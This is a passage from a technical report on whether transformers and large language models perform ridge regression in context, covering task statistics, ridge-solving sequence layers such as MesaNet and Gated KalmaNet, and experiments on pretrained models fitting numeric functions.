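If this account is right, the number of training tasks matters less than their statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 3 dimensions with only four tasks, chosen to have zero mean and identity covariance. The vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) have this property. With 96 examples per prompt, a network with a fixed first layer predicted new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of recall after a billion training prompts. Larger random samples of tasks help because their mean, covariance and higher statistics are closer to those of the Gaussian distribution.

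However, the degree-3 term is a poor substitute for ridge on short prompts. It is the single gradient step with the best step size for noiseless answers, and Turnbull and Simon calculate that on average it recovers a fraction n/(n + d + 1) of the weight vector. This is 96 per cent in the experiment with four tasks, but only 64 per cent for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. Their theory explains why a rule that works on new tasks comes before recall, but does not fully explain why transformers get as close to ridge as they do. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that can learn features acquire other terms useful for new tasks earlier than kernels do.

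They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, with the same dimension, prompt length and noise as Raventós and colleagues used. Every set of tasks had zero mean and identity covariance, and the sets differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the networks approached ridge at first. The network trained on ordinary Gaussian samples was the first to move to recall, and the one whose tasks had 30 per cent of the usual excess kurtosis moved later. The network whose tasks had no excess kurtosis stayed close to ridge throughout training, although 256 tasks is far below the threshold of 2¹⁴.

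This is direct evidence that transformers use the higher-order statistics of the tasks to recall them. It is also hard to reconcile with Wurgaft and colleagues' complexity measure, because lists of 256 vectors should compress to about the same size whether their excess kurtosis is reduced or zero. The best achievable losses differed too little to explain the delay. File size may therefore be a proxy for how hard a list is to learn, which depends on the list's statistics as well as its length.

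### Whether the result is Bayesian

None of the later researchers disputes that ridge differs from the Bayesian prediction when the prior is the list of pretraining tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the issue is the choice of prior. If training resembles Bayesian inference over strategies, with a prior that favours simple ones, then ridge can be the rational choice despite its higher training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these assumptions. Their evidence is the formula's accuracy, but they fitted the strength of the simplicity preference to the networks' behaviour rather than deriving it independently.

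Kernel regression is a form of ridge regression, so it also has a Bayesian interpretation. Its Gaussian prior is on the coefficients of its features and favours low-degree polynomials. In both accounts, the Bayesian inference happens during training, so they do not imply that the trained network compares ridge with recall when it receives a prompt.

The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted gives the two strategies the same weights for every prompt at a given stage of training, whereas a fully Bayesian predictor would also take the prompt into account. In the example with two pretraining tasks, when each of the two examples appears ten times, the answers are about four million times more probable under the Gaussian prior than under the list. Even a predictor that had strongly favoured recall after training should then switch to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only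 on prompts from the pretraining tasks, where such a switch would rarely be justified. Prompts from new tasks would better test whether a network that partly relies on recall makes the switch.

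## Sequence models that solve a ridge problem by design

In the experiments so far, any resemblance between a network and ridge regression came from training alone. Other researchers have built the regression into the architecture, so that a layer solves a least-squares problem on its context regardless of the training data. They do this to save memory and computation. Softmax attention stores every earlier key and value, and its computation per token grows with the length of the context, whereas a fitted weight matrix stays the same size however long the text is.

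### A layer's memory as a regression

Suppose each key kᵢ in an attention layer is an input and its value vᵢ is the correct output. A memory is then a function fitted to return roughly vᵢ when given kᵢ, and reading the memory means evaluating this function at the current token's query vector q. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes sequence layers this way and, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, calls the approach test-time regression, because the fitting happens while the model processes the sequence.

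If the function is linear, the memory is a matrix Φ and its output is Φq. Each row of Φ is a weight vector like the w of earlier sections, fitted to one coordinate of the values. Several known layers differ only in the loss they use to fit Φ and in how far they minimise it.

Linear attention takes one gradient step per token on the loss −vᵀΦk. This gives the update Φ ← Φ + βvkᵀ, where β is the step size. The loss rewards outputs that point the same way as v but does not penalise overshooting. DeltaNet, a later layer, takes one gradient step on the squared error ½‖v − Φk‖², which gives

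Φ ← Φ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ.

It therefore stores only the part of v that the memory does not yet predict. But at each step both layers process only the newest pair, whereas ridge regression fully minimises the squared error on all pairs plus the penalty.

Softmax attention also solves a regression problem, as Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) show in *Gated KalmaNet*. Its output is the vector v that minimises

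Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·q/√m) ‖v − vᵢ‖²,

where m is the number of coordinates in a key. Setting the gradient to zero gives the usual softmax average of the values. Softmax attention thus fits a constant instead of a linear function, but it fits a new one for every query, with weights that favour similar keys. This is why it needs all the old pairs.

The rules differ when keys overlap. Suppose a memory receives the key (1, 0) with the value 3, then the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 1. The table shows what each rule returns when the query equals one of the two keys, with β = 1 for the first two rules.

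| Rule | Loss | Minimised | First key (3) | Second key (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | −vᵀΦk, newest pair | One step | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| DeltaNet | Squared error, newest pair | One step | 2.52 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | Squared error, all pairs, plus penalty | Fully | 2.35 | 1.11 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.033 | Squared error, all pairs, plus penalty | Fully | 2.88 | 1.04 |
| Softmax attention | Weighted squared error, all pairs | Fully | 2.14 | 1.86 |

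DeltaNet fits the second pair exactly but recalls the first less accurately as a result. Ridge regression recalls both well if λ is small. With λ = 0.25, its output for the first key is worse than DeltaNet's, so solving the ridge problem fully does not guarantee better recall. Softmax attention does poorly here because the two keys are similar and the scores are small. If the query were multiplied by ten, it would return 2.89 and 1.11. Softmax attention can sharpen recall in this way for many more than m keys, whereas a linear memory can hold at most m orthogonal keys.

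### The Mesa layer

Johannes von Oswald led the 2023 work that found gradient steps in trained attention layers, and his group then designed a layer that goes straight to the minimum. Its current form appears in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to the mesa-optimizers of the 2023 work. For each token, a head of the Mesa layer does the following:

1. It computes a key, a query and a value, and scales the key and the query to length one. It also computes a forget gate γ and an input gate β, both between 0 and 1.
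2. It updates two running sums, G ← γG + βvkᵀ and H ← γH + βkkᵀ.
3. It solves (H + Λ)q* = q for the vector q*.
4. It outputs Gq*.

The output is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, which is the ridge formula for vector-valued answers, with H corresponding to XᵀX and G to Xᵀy. Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers learned in training and then fixed, so each coordinate has its own ridge parameter. In the worked prompt, with λ = 1 and unscaled keys, G is (8, 1) and H + Λ is diagonal with entries 5 and 2. The query (1, 1) becomes q* = (0.2, 0.5), and the output is 8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1, the ridge prediction.

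The forget gates turn this into a weighted regression. Each pair is weighted in proportion to the product of all the γ values since it arrived, so older pairs count less, but the penalty does not shrink with them.

An earlier Mesa layer updated the inverse directly, one token at a time, with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Forgetting makes this unstable, because multiplying H by γ divides its inverse by γ, and the inverse can then grow without limit. Forgetting also makes the penalty disappear, since the penalty enters only at the start. The updates have to run one after another, which makes poor use of processors built for large matrix products. At about 400 million parameters, the earlier version trained roughly ten times more slowly. It also could not use forget gates, and its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was about 23 per cent higher.

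The new version uses the conjugate gradient method, which Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952. Like gradient descent, it improves a guess step by step, but it chooses each new direction so that the step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. With exact arithmetic, it reaches the solution in at most as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. On the worked prompt, starting from zero, it predicts 2.57 after one step and exactly 2.1 after two. Gradient descent on the penalised error needed eight steps to come within 0.01 of that value.

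The method never needs the inverse. All it needs from the matrix is its product with a vector p,

(H + Λ)p = Σᵢ ζᵢkᵢ(kᵢ·p) + Λp,

where ζᵢ is the weight left on pair i. The sum is linear attention with keys in the place of values, so existing fast code for linear attention can compute it for many positions at once. Newton's method would need fewer steps, but each would multiply two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

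Each solver step therefore takes about as much computation as one linear attention layer. With k steps and keys of m coordinates, the solve takes on the order of km² operations per token, while softmax attention takes on the order of mt for a context of t tokens. MesaNet normally uses 30 steps and m = 128. Ignoring constant factors, its solve takes fewer operations than softmax attention only when the context is longer than about 3,800 tokens.

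Most heads do not need 30 solver steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in almost every layer, one or two heads had a condition number that grew as the text went on, while the condition numbers of the other heads stayed low. The heads with growing condition numbers were often those that hardly forget. When the solver stopped once its error fell to a ten-thousandth of the initial error, the model predicted as well as with 30 steps but used only about nine on average. Lowering the fixed number of steps mainly worsened predictions for later tokens.

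### Results on text

Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with about 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The models shared an architecture and data but differed in the layer that moves information between tokens. They chose each model's learning rate separately. The table gives the average perplexity on six text collections (lower is better) and the average accuracy on six tasks that ask for a fact from the prompt. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet are the layers described above with forget gates added.

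| Layer | Perplexity, 140M | 440M | 1B | Recall (%), 140M | 440M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 20.62 | 16.05 | 14.03 | 28.1 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| DeltaNet | 20.49 | 16.00 | 14.05 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 20.35 | 15.79 | 13.87 | 27.8 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| Mesa | 20.34 | 15.67 | 13.79 | 28.2 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Softmax attention | 19.89 | 15.66 | 13.79 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

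MesaNet, which solves the ridge problem in full, had lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet at every size, but by less than one per cent. At the two larger sizes, its average perplexity was essentially the same as the transformer's. It predicted better than the transformer from the start of the text to somewhere past the 500th token, and worse after that.

The transformer remained clearly better at recall. At 1 billion parameters, the two models were almost equal on SQuAD, a question-answering test whose answers mostly lie in the last thousand tokens of the prompt. On FDA, whose answers are usually near the beginning of a document of about 2,000 tokens, the transformer scored 71 per cent and MesaNet 33 per cent. A fixed-size memory has to select what to keep before the question arrives, while softmax attention can still use the earlier tokens afterwards.

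Two few-shot tests come closer to in-context learning as this report uses the term. Given 100 worked examples of unscrambling words, the 1-billion-parameter MesaNet was right 10.1 per cent of the time and the transformer 7.0 per cent. Given 50 example translations, the transformer did better. Among the 440-million-parameter models, it scored 5.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while MesaNet scored 3.8. All these scores are low, so they are weak evidence of how either layer would learn a task in a strong model.

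### How λ keeps the arithmetic stable

A model with many layers solves millions of such linear systems for a batch of text, and λ keeps their condition numbers low. The table shows roughly how many steps it takes to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000, according to the standard convergence rates.

| Condition number | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradient or Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 176 | 25 |
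| 500 | 1,727 | 77 |

In MesaNet, the entries of Λ never fall below 0.25, a limit that von Oswald and colleagues found by trial. Text with long runs of the same token, such as the blank spaces in computer code, still caused problems because each repetition adds the same kkᵀ to H. Over 2,048 tokens with no forgetting and β = 1, one eigenvalue would reach 2,048. They therefore capped the forget gate at 0.9975 for tokens with β = 1, which keeps that eigenvalue just below 400.

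When Λ is much larger than H, the inverse is nearly Λ⁻¹, so the Mesa layer becomes linear attention again and no longer solves a regression. Ridge regression with a large λ similarly reduces to one small gradient step. In a side experiment, von Oswald and colleagues set Λ to at least 49 to make the layer behave like linear attention, which let the network track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

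Peng and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services and the University of Pennsylvania, set λ by a rule instead. Their layer, Gated KalmaNet, keeps the same two sums but uses

λ = a‖H‖_F, with a = 0.02,

where ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H. No eigenvalue of H exceeds this number and none is negative, so the condition number is at most (‖H‖_F + λ)/λ = (1 + a)/a = 51 for every text.

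This penalty grows with the evidence, unlike the constant σ²/τ² in the Bayesian argument. Without forgetting, repeating every pair in the context ten times would multiply G, H and λ by ten and leave the output unchanged. Gated KalmaNet would therefore fail the repetition test for ridge with a fixed λ.

The rule can also suppress values stored under rare keys. Suppose one key occurs 10,000 times and another, at right angles to it, occurs once. Without forgetting, λ is then about 200, and the memory keeps only about 0.5 per cent of the value stored under the rare key. With λ = 0.25 it would keep 80 per cent. This effect may have contributed to Gated KalmaNet's poor result on one synthetic test, in which most words can repeat more than 10,000 times and the answer appears once. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the regression loss, which they say gives too much weight to irrelevant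 repeated tokens, but a penalty that grows with the repetitions would make it worse.

They solve the system with Chebyshev iteration, which adds momentum, a fraction of the previous step, to each gradient step. Its step sizes follow a fixed schedule that requires upper and lower limits on the eigenvalues, and the rule for λ provides both. Conjugate gradient instead computes its step sizes from the data as it runs. In tests on random problems, conjugate gradient was faster over the first few steps, but Chebyshev iteration caught up by the tenth and ended with the smaller error.

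The two layers differed more in training. Storing every solver step to compute gradients would take too much memory, so both layers use a shortcut that treats the solution as exact. With conjugate gradient, the resulting gradients were off by about 0.1 per cent in a single layer, but in a five-layer network the error was almost as large as the gradient itself. With Chebyshev iteration, the error stayed near one part in a million, because r Chebyshev steps multiply q by a fixed polynomial in the matrix. Peng and colleagues prove that, since this polynomial does not depend on q, the shortcut gives exactly the same gradient for q as backpropagating through the steps.

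### The dispute over 16-bit numbers

Peng and colleagues criticise MesaNet for neglecting rounding errors. Large models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative precision of about 0.007. The worst-case relative error of a solution is this precision times the condition number. Peng and colleagues read a condition number of up to 500 from MesaNet's measurements, so the worst-case error is 3.5 times the size of the solution. They also report getting invalid numbers in various settings when they tried to train with the public MesaNet code.

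The calculation does not describe the models that von Oswald and colleagues trained, because their solver multiplied matrices in 32-bit precision and they used 16 bits only outside the solver. At 32 bits, the same worst-case error is below one part in ten thousand. Von Oswald and colleagues also warned that lower precision on graphics processors might need more work. So the criticism applies to running the solver in 16 bits, where Gated KalmaNet's limit of 51 lowers the worst-case error but still allows it to reach 0.36.

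Peng and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in which their layer used a constant λ of 0.25. Its gradients spiked, and its training loss was higher than with the adaptive rule. Rounding could have contributed, but so could the solver, which always stops after 30 steps. That can leave about 7 per cent of the initial error at a condition number of 500, compared with 0.02 per cent at 51. The experiment shows that their layer needs the adaptive λ, but this may not be true of MesaNet, which has a different solver and a limit on its forget gate.

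### Long contexts and hybrids

Gated KalmaNet is named after the Kalman filter, a 1960 method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. If the state never changes and the noise is Gaussian, the filter's estimate is the posterior mean, which is the ridge regression solution. Peng and colleagues show that DeltaNet follows from the same filter, assuming that uncertainty about the state is always equal in all directions.

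This derivation might suggest that remembering the whole past optimally is what makes the layer good. Their own comparisons suggest otherwise. They trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged the scores on ten short tasks:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 63.9 |
| Gated KalmaNet | 58.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 57.0 |
| Mamba2 (linear attention with a forget gate) | 55.9 |
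| DeltaNet | 51.3 |
| Gated KalmaNet without forgetting | 50.5 |

Without forgetting, the layer solves a ridge problem in which every past token counts equally, and it scored lower than layers that take one approximate step per token. Adding forgetting raised its score by 8.4 points. When both layers used forgetting, solving the ridge problem in full scored 1.9 points higher than Gated DeltaNet, but it gave no improvement at 440 million parameters.

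Gated KalmaNet mixes the solved query with the original one in proportions that depend on the token, so its output is not a pure ridge prediction either. It lies between the outputs of ridge regression and linear attention. Removing this mixture hardly affected performance on the short tasks but made the model worse on long contexts overall.

For long contexts, Peng and colleagues trained the models further on 25 billion tokens from documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Gated KalmaNet then did at least 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than the other fixed-memory layers at answering questions from retrieved passages and long documents. On synthetic recall tests, it kept up with them only at 4,000 tokens. In many-shot in-context learning, where the model classifies a new sentence after many labelled ones in the prompt, none of the fixed-memory models did much better than chance, including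 Gated KalmaNet, which fits a regression to the context in every layer.

Adding a few attention layers removed much of the deficit. A hybrid with 26 Gated KalmaNet layers and 4 softmax attention layers scored 64.6 on the short tasks, slightly above the transformer. The score on FDA rose from 13 to 53 per cent, and long-context results improved in all four groups of tests, including in-context learning. Peng and colleagues have since released hybrids with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but their published accuracy comparisons go up to only 2.8 billion. *Priming* (2026) describes how to convert trained transformers into such hybrids. It also adds an input gate like MesaNet's to Gated KalmaNet. Peng and colleagues report that this gate helps more as the context gets longer.

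### Why this is not evidence about transformers

These models show that ridge regression is a useful rule for a memory of limited size, but not that ordinary transformers use it. A Mesa layer computes a ridge solution because its designers built in a solver, which ordinary transformers lack. Training determines only which keys, values and gates the solver receives.

The regressions in these layers also differ from those in earlier sections, where a whole network predicted the answer to a query from pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the prompt. Each head in these layers fits its own value vectors to its own keys, and the model's prediction of the next word depends on many such fits, with other layers in between. Even a single Mesa head, as built, would not solve the earlier prompts. It applies a nonlinear function to each key and then scales the key to length one, so doubling an input xᵢ can leave its key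 almost unchanged although the answer yᵢ doubles. MesaNet would have to learn to undo this, and experiments would again be needed to tell whether it had.

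## Do large language models fit linear functions this way?

A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next token of ordinary text, not by training on millions of random linear problems. Given a list of inputs and answers, it can still continue with a plausible number, but it is hard to tell whether it computes that number with anything like ridge regression.

### Numbers as text

In the earlier experiments, the network received each number as a coordinate of a vector, which it could use directly, whereas a language model receives digits. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". The model has to recover the size of each number from such tokens before it can fit a function, and then turn its estimate back into digits.

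The last step, writing out the answer, can distort a correct estimate. Most studies let the model write the most probable token at each position. Suppose its probabilities for the answer followed a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. The first token would then have a 42 per cent chance of being a minus sign and a 37 per cent chance of being "0". The model would write the minus sign, then the likeliest digits after it, and give an answer near −0.0, although the mean of its distribution is 0.2.

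A language model's prior is also different. It comes from the training text, and nobody knows what λ it implies. It can change with the wording of the prompt, because variable names like "depth" and "width" suggest more about a relationship than "x₁" and "x₂" do.

Current models can also write out a calculation before answering, or run a program that solves the ridge problem exactly. Such an answer shows that the model can use the method, but gives little evidence about what its layers do with the examples when it answers immediately. The tests below use immediate answers unless stated otherwise.

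### Linear data

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models of the time 50 examples of a linear function and told them to output only the next number. The weights came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100, and the main tests had one to three input variables. They ranked the models against standard statistical methods over 100 random datasets. With three variables, only one of which affected the answer, the average absolute errors included:

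| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 31 methods, behind linear regression and linear regression with polynomial terms. All the language models did better than simple guesses such as the average of the earlier answers.

Claude 3 Opus's result is close to the best possible. Vacareanu and colleagues rounded the inputs to two decimal places, and with an average weight of 50 this rounding alone causes an average error of about 0.125. The result also rules out noticeable shrinkage. With 50 examples, ridge with λ = 1 would shrink the weight by about 2 per cent and add an error of roughly 0.8. But the data had no noise, so no shrinkage was needed, and with so many examples the test shows only that Claude could fit a simple linear function, not which method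 it used.

To reduce the risk that the models had seen the data in training, Vacareanu and colleagues used several random seeds, wrote new non-linear functions and included Falcon 40B, whose training data is public. They acknowledge that these steps do not rule this out. One of the new functions was a rising line with waves in it, and eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. Ridge regression on the raw input can only fit a straight line, so these models cannot have been using it on this function.

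*Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) notes that these tests used few variables. It also distinguishes between learning a new relationship from the prompt and using the examples as cues to recall stored knowledge. This is much the same distinction as the one between ridge regression and recall in the small transformers.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius tested GPT-4o-mini on linear functions of ten variables, with weights between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With Gaussian inputs, its average absolute error was 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with either 20 or 500. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 1.53, while least squares would have an error below 0.12 with 20 examples and about 0.08 with 500. A ridge learner with a fixed λ improves with more examples, so GPT-4o-mini was not behaving like one. The text format alone does not explain the failure, because fine-tuning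 the same model on 4,000 examples lowered its error to 0.12.

The order of the examples also mattered. With skewed inputs and 10 examples, reversing the order raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. When the prompt stated that the order had no meaning, the error after reversal was still 1.26. Renaming the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed the error by as much as 82 per cent. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found smaller effects, of at most 10 per cent, in Llama-3-8B. Both models are small and date from 2024, so current models may be much less sensitive.

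None of these studies compares a model's individual predictions with those of ridge regression over a range of λ, as Akyürek and colleagues did for small transformers. Such tests on pretrained language models appear to be very rare, if any exist.

### Curved functions

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, come closer, with an ideal predictor that belongs to the ridge family. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. If the noise has variance σ², the best prediction is

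ŷ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where K holds the kernel values between the prompt inputs and k those between the prompt inputs and the query. This is the dual form of ridge regression, with the kernel in place of the dot product.

Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions for each combination of kernel and number of inputs, using two smooth and two rough kernels and one to four inputs. They gave the models between 0 and 49 examples. As the number of examples grew, the errors of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters generally approached those of Gaussian process regression. The Qwen-3 errors stayed well below the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the nearest example. Other model families did worse. The largest Llama model only occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and the Mistral models performed very poorly.

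The nearest neighbour method is easy to beat here. Akata and colleagues give a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With these values, copying the answer of an example at exactly the same input gives an average error of 0.036, the same as always answering zero. The models even did better than Gaussian process regression on some rapidly varying functions. No method can do so on average if the regression has the right kernel and noise level, so the result must be due to either chance or an imperfect baseline.

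To infer which functions the models are biased towards, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. For functions of one input, rough kernels scored highest. Much of this is an artefact, because rough kernels leave more uncertainty and so assign reasonable probability to a wider range of predictions. Rough kernels also scored higher when Akata and colleagues tested Gaussian processes that had a smooth kernel in place of the language models. After a correction, smoother kernels scored higher in some cases, but the models still seemed biased towards functions that vary over short distances. Akata and colleagues did not include a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, which would have tested for ordinary ridge regression.

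### What the variable names add

When the examples don't determine the weights, a language model can use what it knows about the variables to choose them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Variable names provide priors* on five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with 25 tasks based on physical formulas. Each formula had two inputs with different roles, such as the width and depth of a beam. The two inputs were always equal in the prompt examples, so the examples could not show which input had which role.

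For a linear formula, such examples determine only the sum of the two weights, and ridge regression splits it equally between them. With neutral names, the models' predictions likewise favored neither role. With real names, the predictions followed the roles the names implied, and they tended to reverse when Ma and colleagues swapped the names.

They then added examples that contradicted the names. On a scale from +1 (the named roles) to −1 (the reverse), five contradicting examples moved the models to −0.86 with neutral names but only to −0.24 with real ones. Ridge regression would behave similarly if the names set a non-zero prior mean, which the examples would gradually outweigh. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of this prior was 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

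Using prompts with 20 examples, Ma and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the cases with at most five contradicting examples. The fitted model then predicted the influence of the names in cases with more than five contradicting examples, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.997 for four of the five language models. This supports Bayesian updating in general, of which ridge is one special case. Letting the language models reason in writing first did not substantially improve their accuracy on real datasets, though Ma and colleagues allowed only a modest amount of reasoning.

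### The dispute over gradient descent

In the small regression transformers, gradient descent improves a weight vector w that exists only in the network's activations. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the bolder claim that examples in a prompt affect a language model much as fine-tuning on them would, as if the examples changed the trained weights θ.

Their argument starts by dropping the softmax. The output of an attention head for a query vector q is then

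(W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q,

where W₀ comes from the text after the examples and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form to the layer's weights, Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is proportional to the error signal for example i. Dai and colleagues therefore call the attention values "meta-gradients". However, any linear attention layer can be written like this, whatever its values contain. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the values are the prediction errors, but nothing in this derivation requires that.

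Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. They fine-tuned the key and value matrices with one step per example, in the order of the prompt. In-context learning corrected 86 per cent of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89 per cent in the larger one. Much of this overlap would occur even if the two methods were unrelated, because in-context learning was far more accurate. On one set of film reviews, examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5 to 92.7 per cent, so they corrected at least 75 per cent of its earlier errors. The reported overlap for that task was 92 per cent.

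Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods changed the attention outputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random outputs. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the original output. With this scaling, two unrelated random changes score 0.25 if each is about 1.7 times as long as the original output. Without it, the smaller model's score fell to 0.10.

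An untrained network, which cannot learn in context, did just as well, with an average score of 0.088 on five tasks compared with 0.086 for the trained model. The trained model did average higher on a measure based on changes in the attention scores, at 0.22 compared with 0.15.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that during in-context learning, a layer can use only information from the layers below it, but the gradient for that layer depends on the layers above. A version of fine-tuning that updates each layer separately came closer to in-context learning, but the average similarity was still low, at 0.17 instead of 0.10.

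Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, base their main objection on the order of the examples. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Language models are sensitive to the order, but gradient descent on all the examples together is not. The same argument rules out exact ridge regression, because its solution doesn't depend on the order either.

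Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on one example at a time, so this objection does not apply directly to their fine-tuning. To address this, Shen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on eight examples in ten different orders. In-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two forms of gradient descent whose results can depend on order. This weakens the comparison with fine-tuning, but in-context learning could still resemble other learners that depend on order, such as gradient descent under a causal mask.

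Shen and colleagues also object that the matrices built by hand to perform gradient descent are almost all zeros, while LLaMA's are not. This argument is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors can fill such matrices with non-zero entries without changing what the layer computes.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shen and colleagues concede that the claim they tested, equivalence for every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong. Deutch and colleagues say a looser correspondence is possible and note that the regression studies use "gradient descent" in a different sense. Johannes von Oswald, first author of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, commented on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that the paper's claim was limited to the simple problems it studied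 and that pretrained models still had to be checked. All the experiments in this dispute used classification, so they provide no direct evidence about how language models fit linear functions.

### Ridge regression on learned features

Language models can fit curves and use the meaning of words, which ridge regression on raw inputs cannot do. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* that a transformer could still use ridge regression if its lower layers first turned each input into useful features and its upper layers ran the regression on those features.

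They tested this on small transformers with synthetic data of the form

y = wᵀΦ(x) + noise,

where Φ is a fixed neural network and w changes with every prompt. The transformer can learn Φ during training but has to infer w from the examples. With Gaussian weights and noise, the best prediction is ridge regression on Φ(x), again with λ = σ²/τ². Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer with a causal mask can approximate this prediction at every position. Its depth is the depth of Φ plus the layers needed for gradient descent.

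The trained networks had 12 layers and came close to the best possible error for several depths and widths of Φ and several noise levels. Probes supported the proposed division of labour between layers. In one network, the features were easiest to recover from the input tokens at layer 5 and appeared in the answer tokens at layer 6. From layer 7 on, the ridge prediction became steadily easier to recover.

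Guo and colleagues also tested the upper layers separately. They replaced the first four layers of a trained network with a single new layer and trained only that layer on ordinary linear problems. The combined network predicted almost optimally. A one-layer transformer trained alone did no better than always predicting zero, so the original upper layers must have done most of the regression.

This is good evidence that small transformers can learn such a division. But a language model would have to learn its features from text and choose suitable ones for each prompt. When Guo and colleagues mixed several feature functions, their networks ended up somewhat further from the optimum.

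### A test for ridge in a language model

A direct test would use neutral variable names and ask the model for only the number. The experimenter would sample a few hundred answers to each prompt and average them to estimate the mean of the model's distribution, rather than taking the most probable digits.

Six examples in three dimensions are enough, with two opposite inputs along each of three perpendicular directions. The input lengths give XᵀX the eigenvalues 16, 4 and 1. Because each pair of inputs sums to zero, adding a constant to every prediction does not change the estimated slopes.

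Ridge regression gives the same prediction whatever the order of the examples. If the model's average prediction varies between the 720 possible orders of the six examples by more than the sampling error, the model is not applying ridge to the whole prompt. How the predictions vary can suggest what it is doing instead. A rule that passes through the examples once usually gives more weight to the last ones, whereas Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found that Llama-3-8B gave most attention to the first and last examples.

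**Linearity in y.** The experimenter keeps the inputs fixed and uses two lists of answers, a and b. Ridge with a fixed λ must satisfy

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0),

where f is the prediction for a given query and f(0) is the prediction when all the answers are zero. Subtracting f(0) allows for a prior mean other than zero. A failure does not rule out ridge with a λ that the model sets from the answers.

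The table compares shrinkage along each direction under five rules, measured as the ratio of the predictions' slope to the least-squares slope. All five are tuned to agree in the best-sampled direction.

| Rule | s = 16 | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Least squares, scaled down | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One gradient step | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Many small gradient steps | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
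| Six large gradient steps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The last rule overshoots back and forth along the first direction. With only two directions, s = 16 and s = 1, the rule would be hard to distinguish from ridge, so the test needs a third direction.

As a control, the same model could calculate the ridge predictions with code and report them in the same format. If its answers do not match the first row, the format or the sampling is too imprecise for the test.

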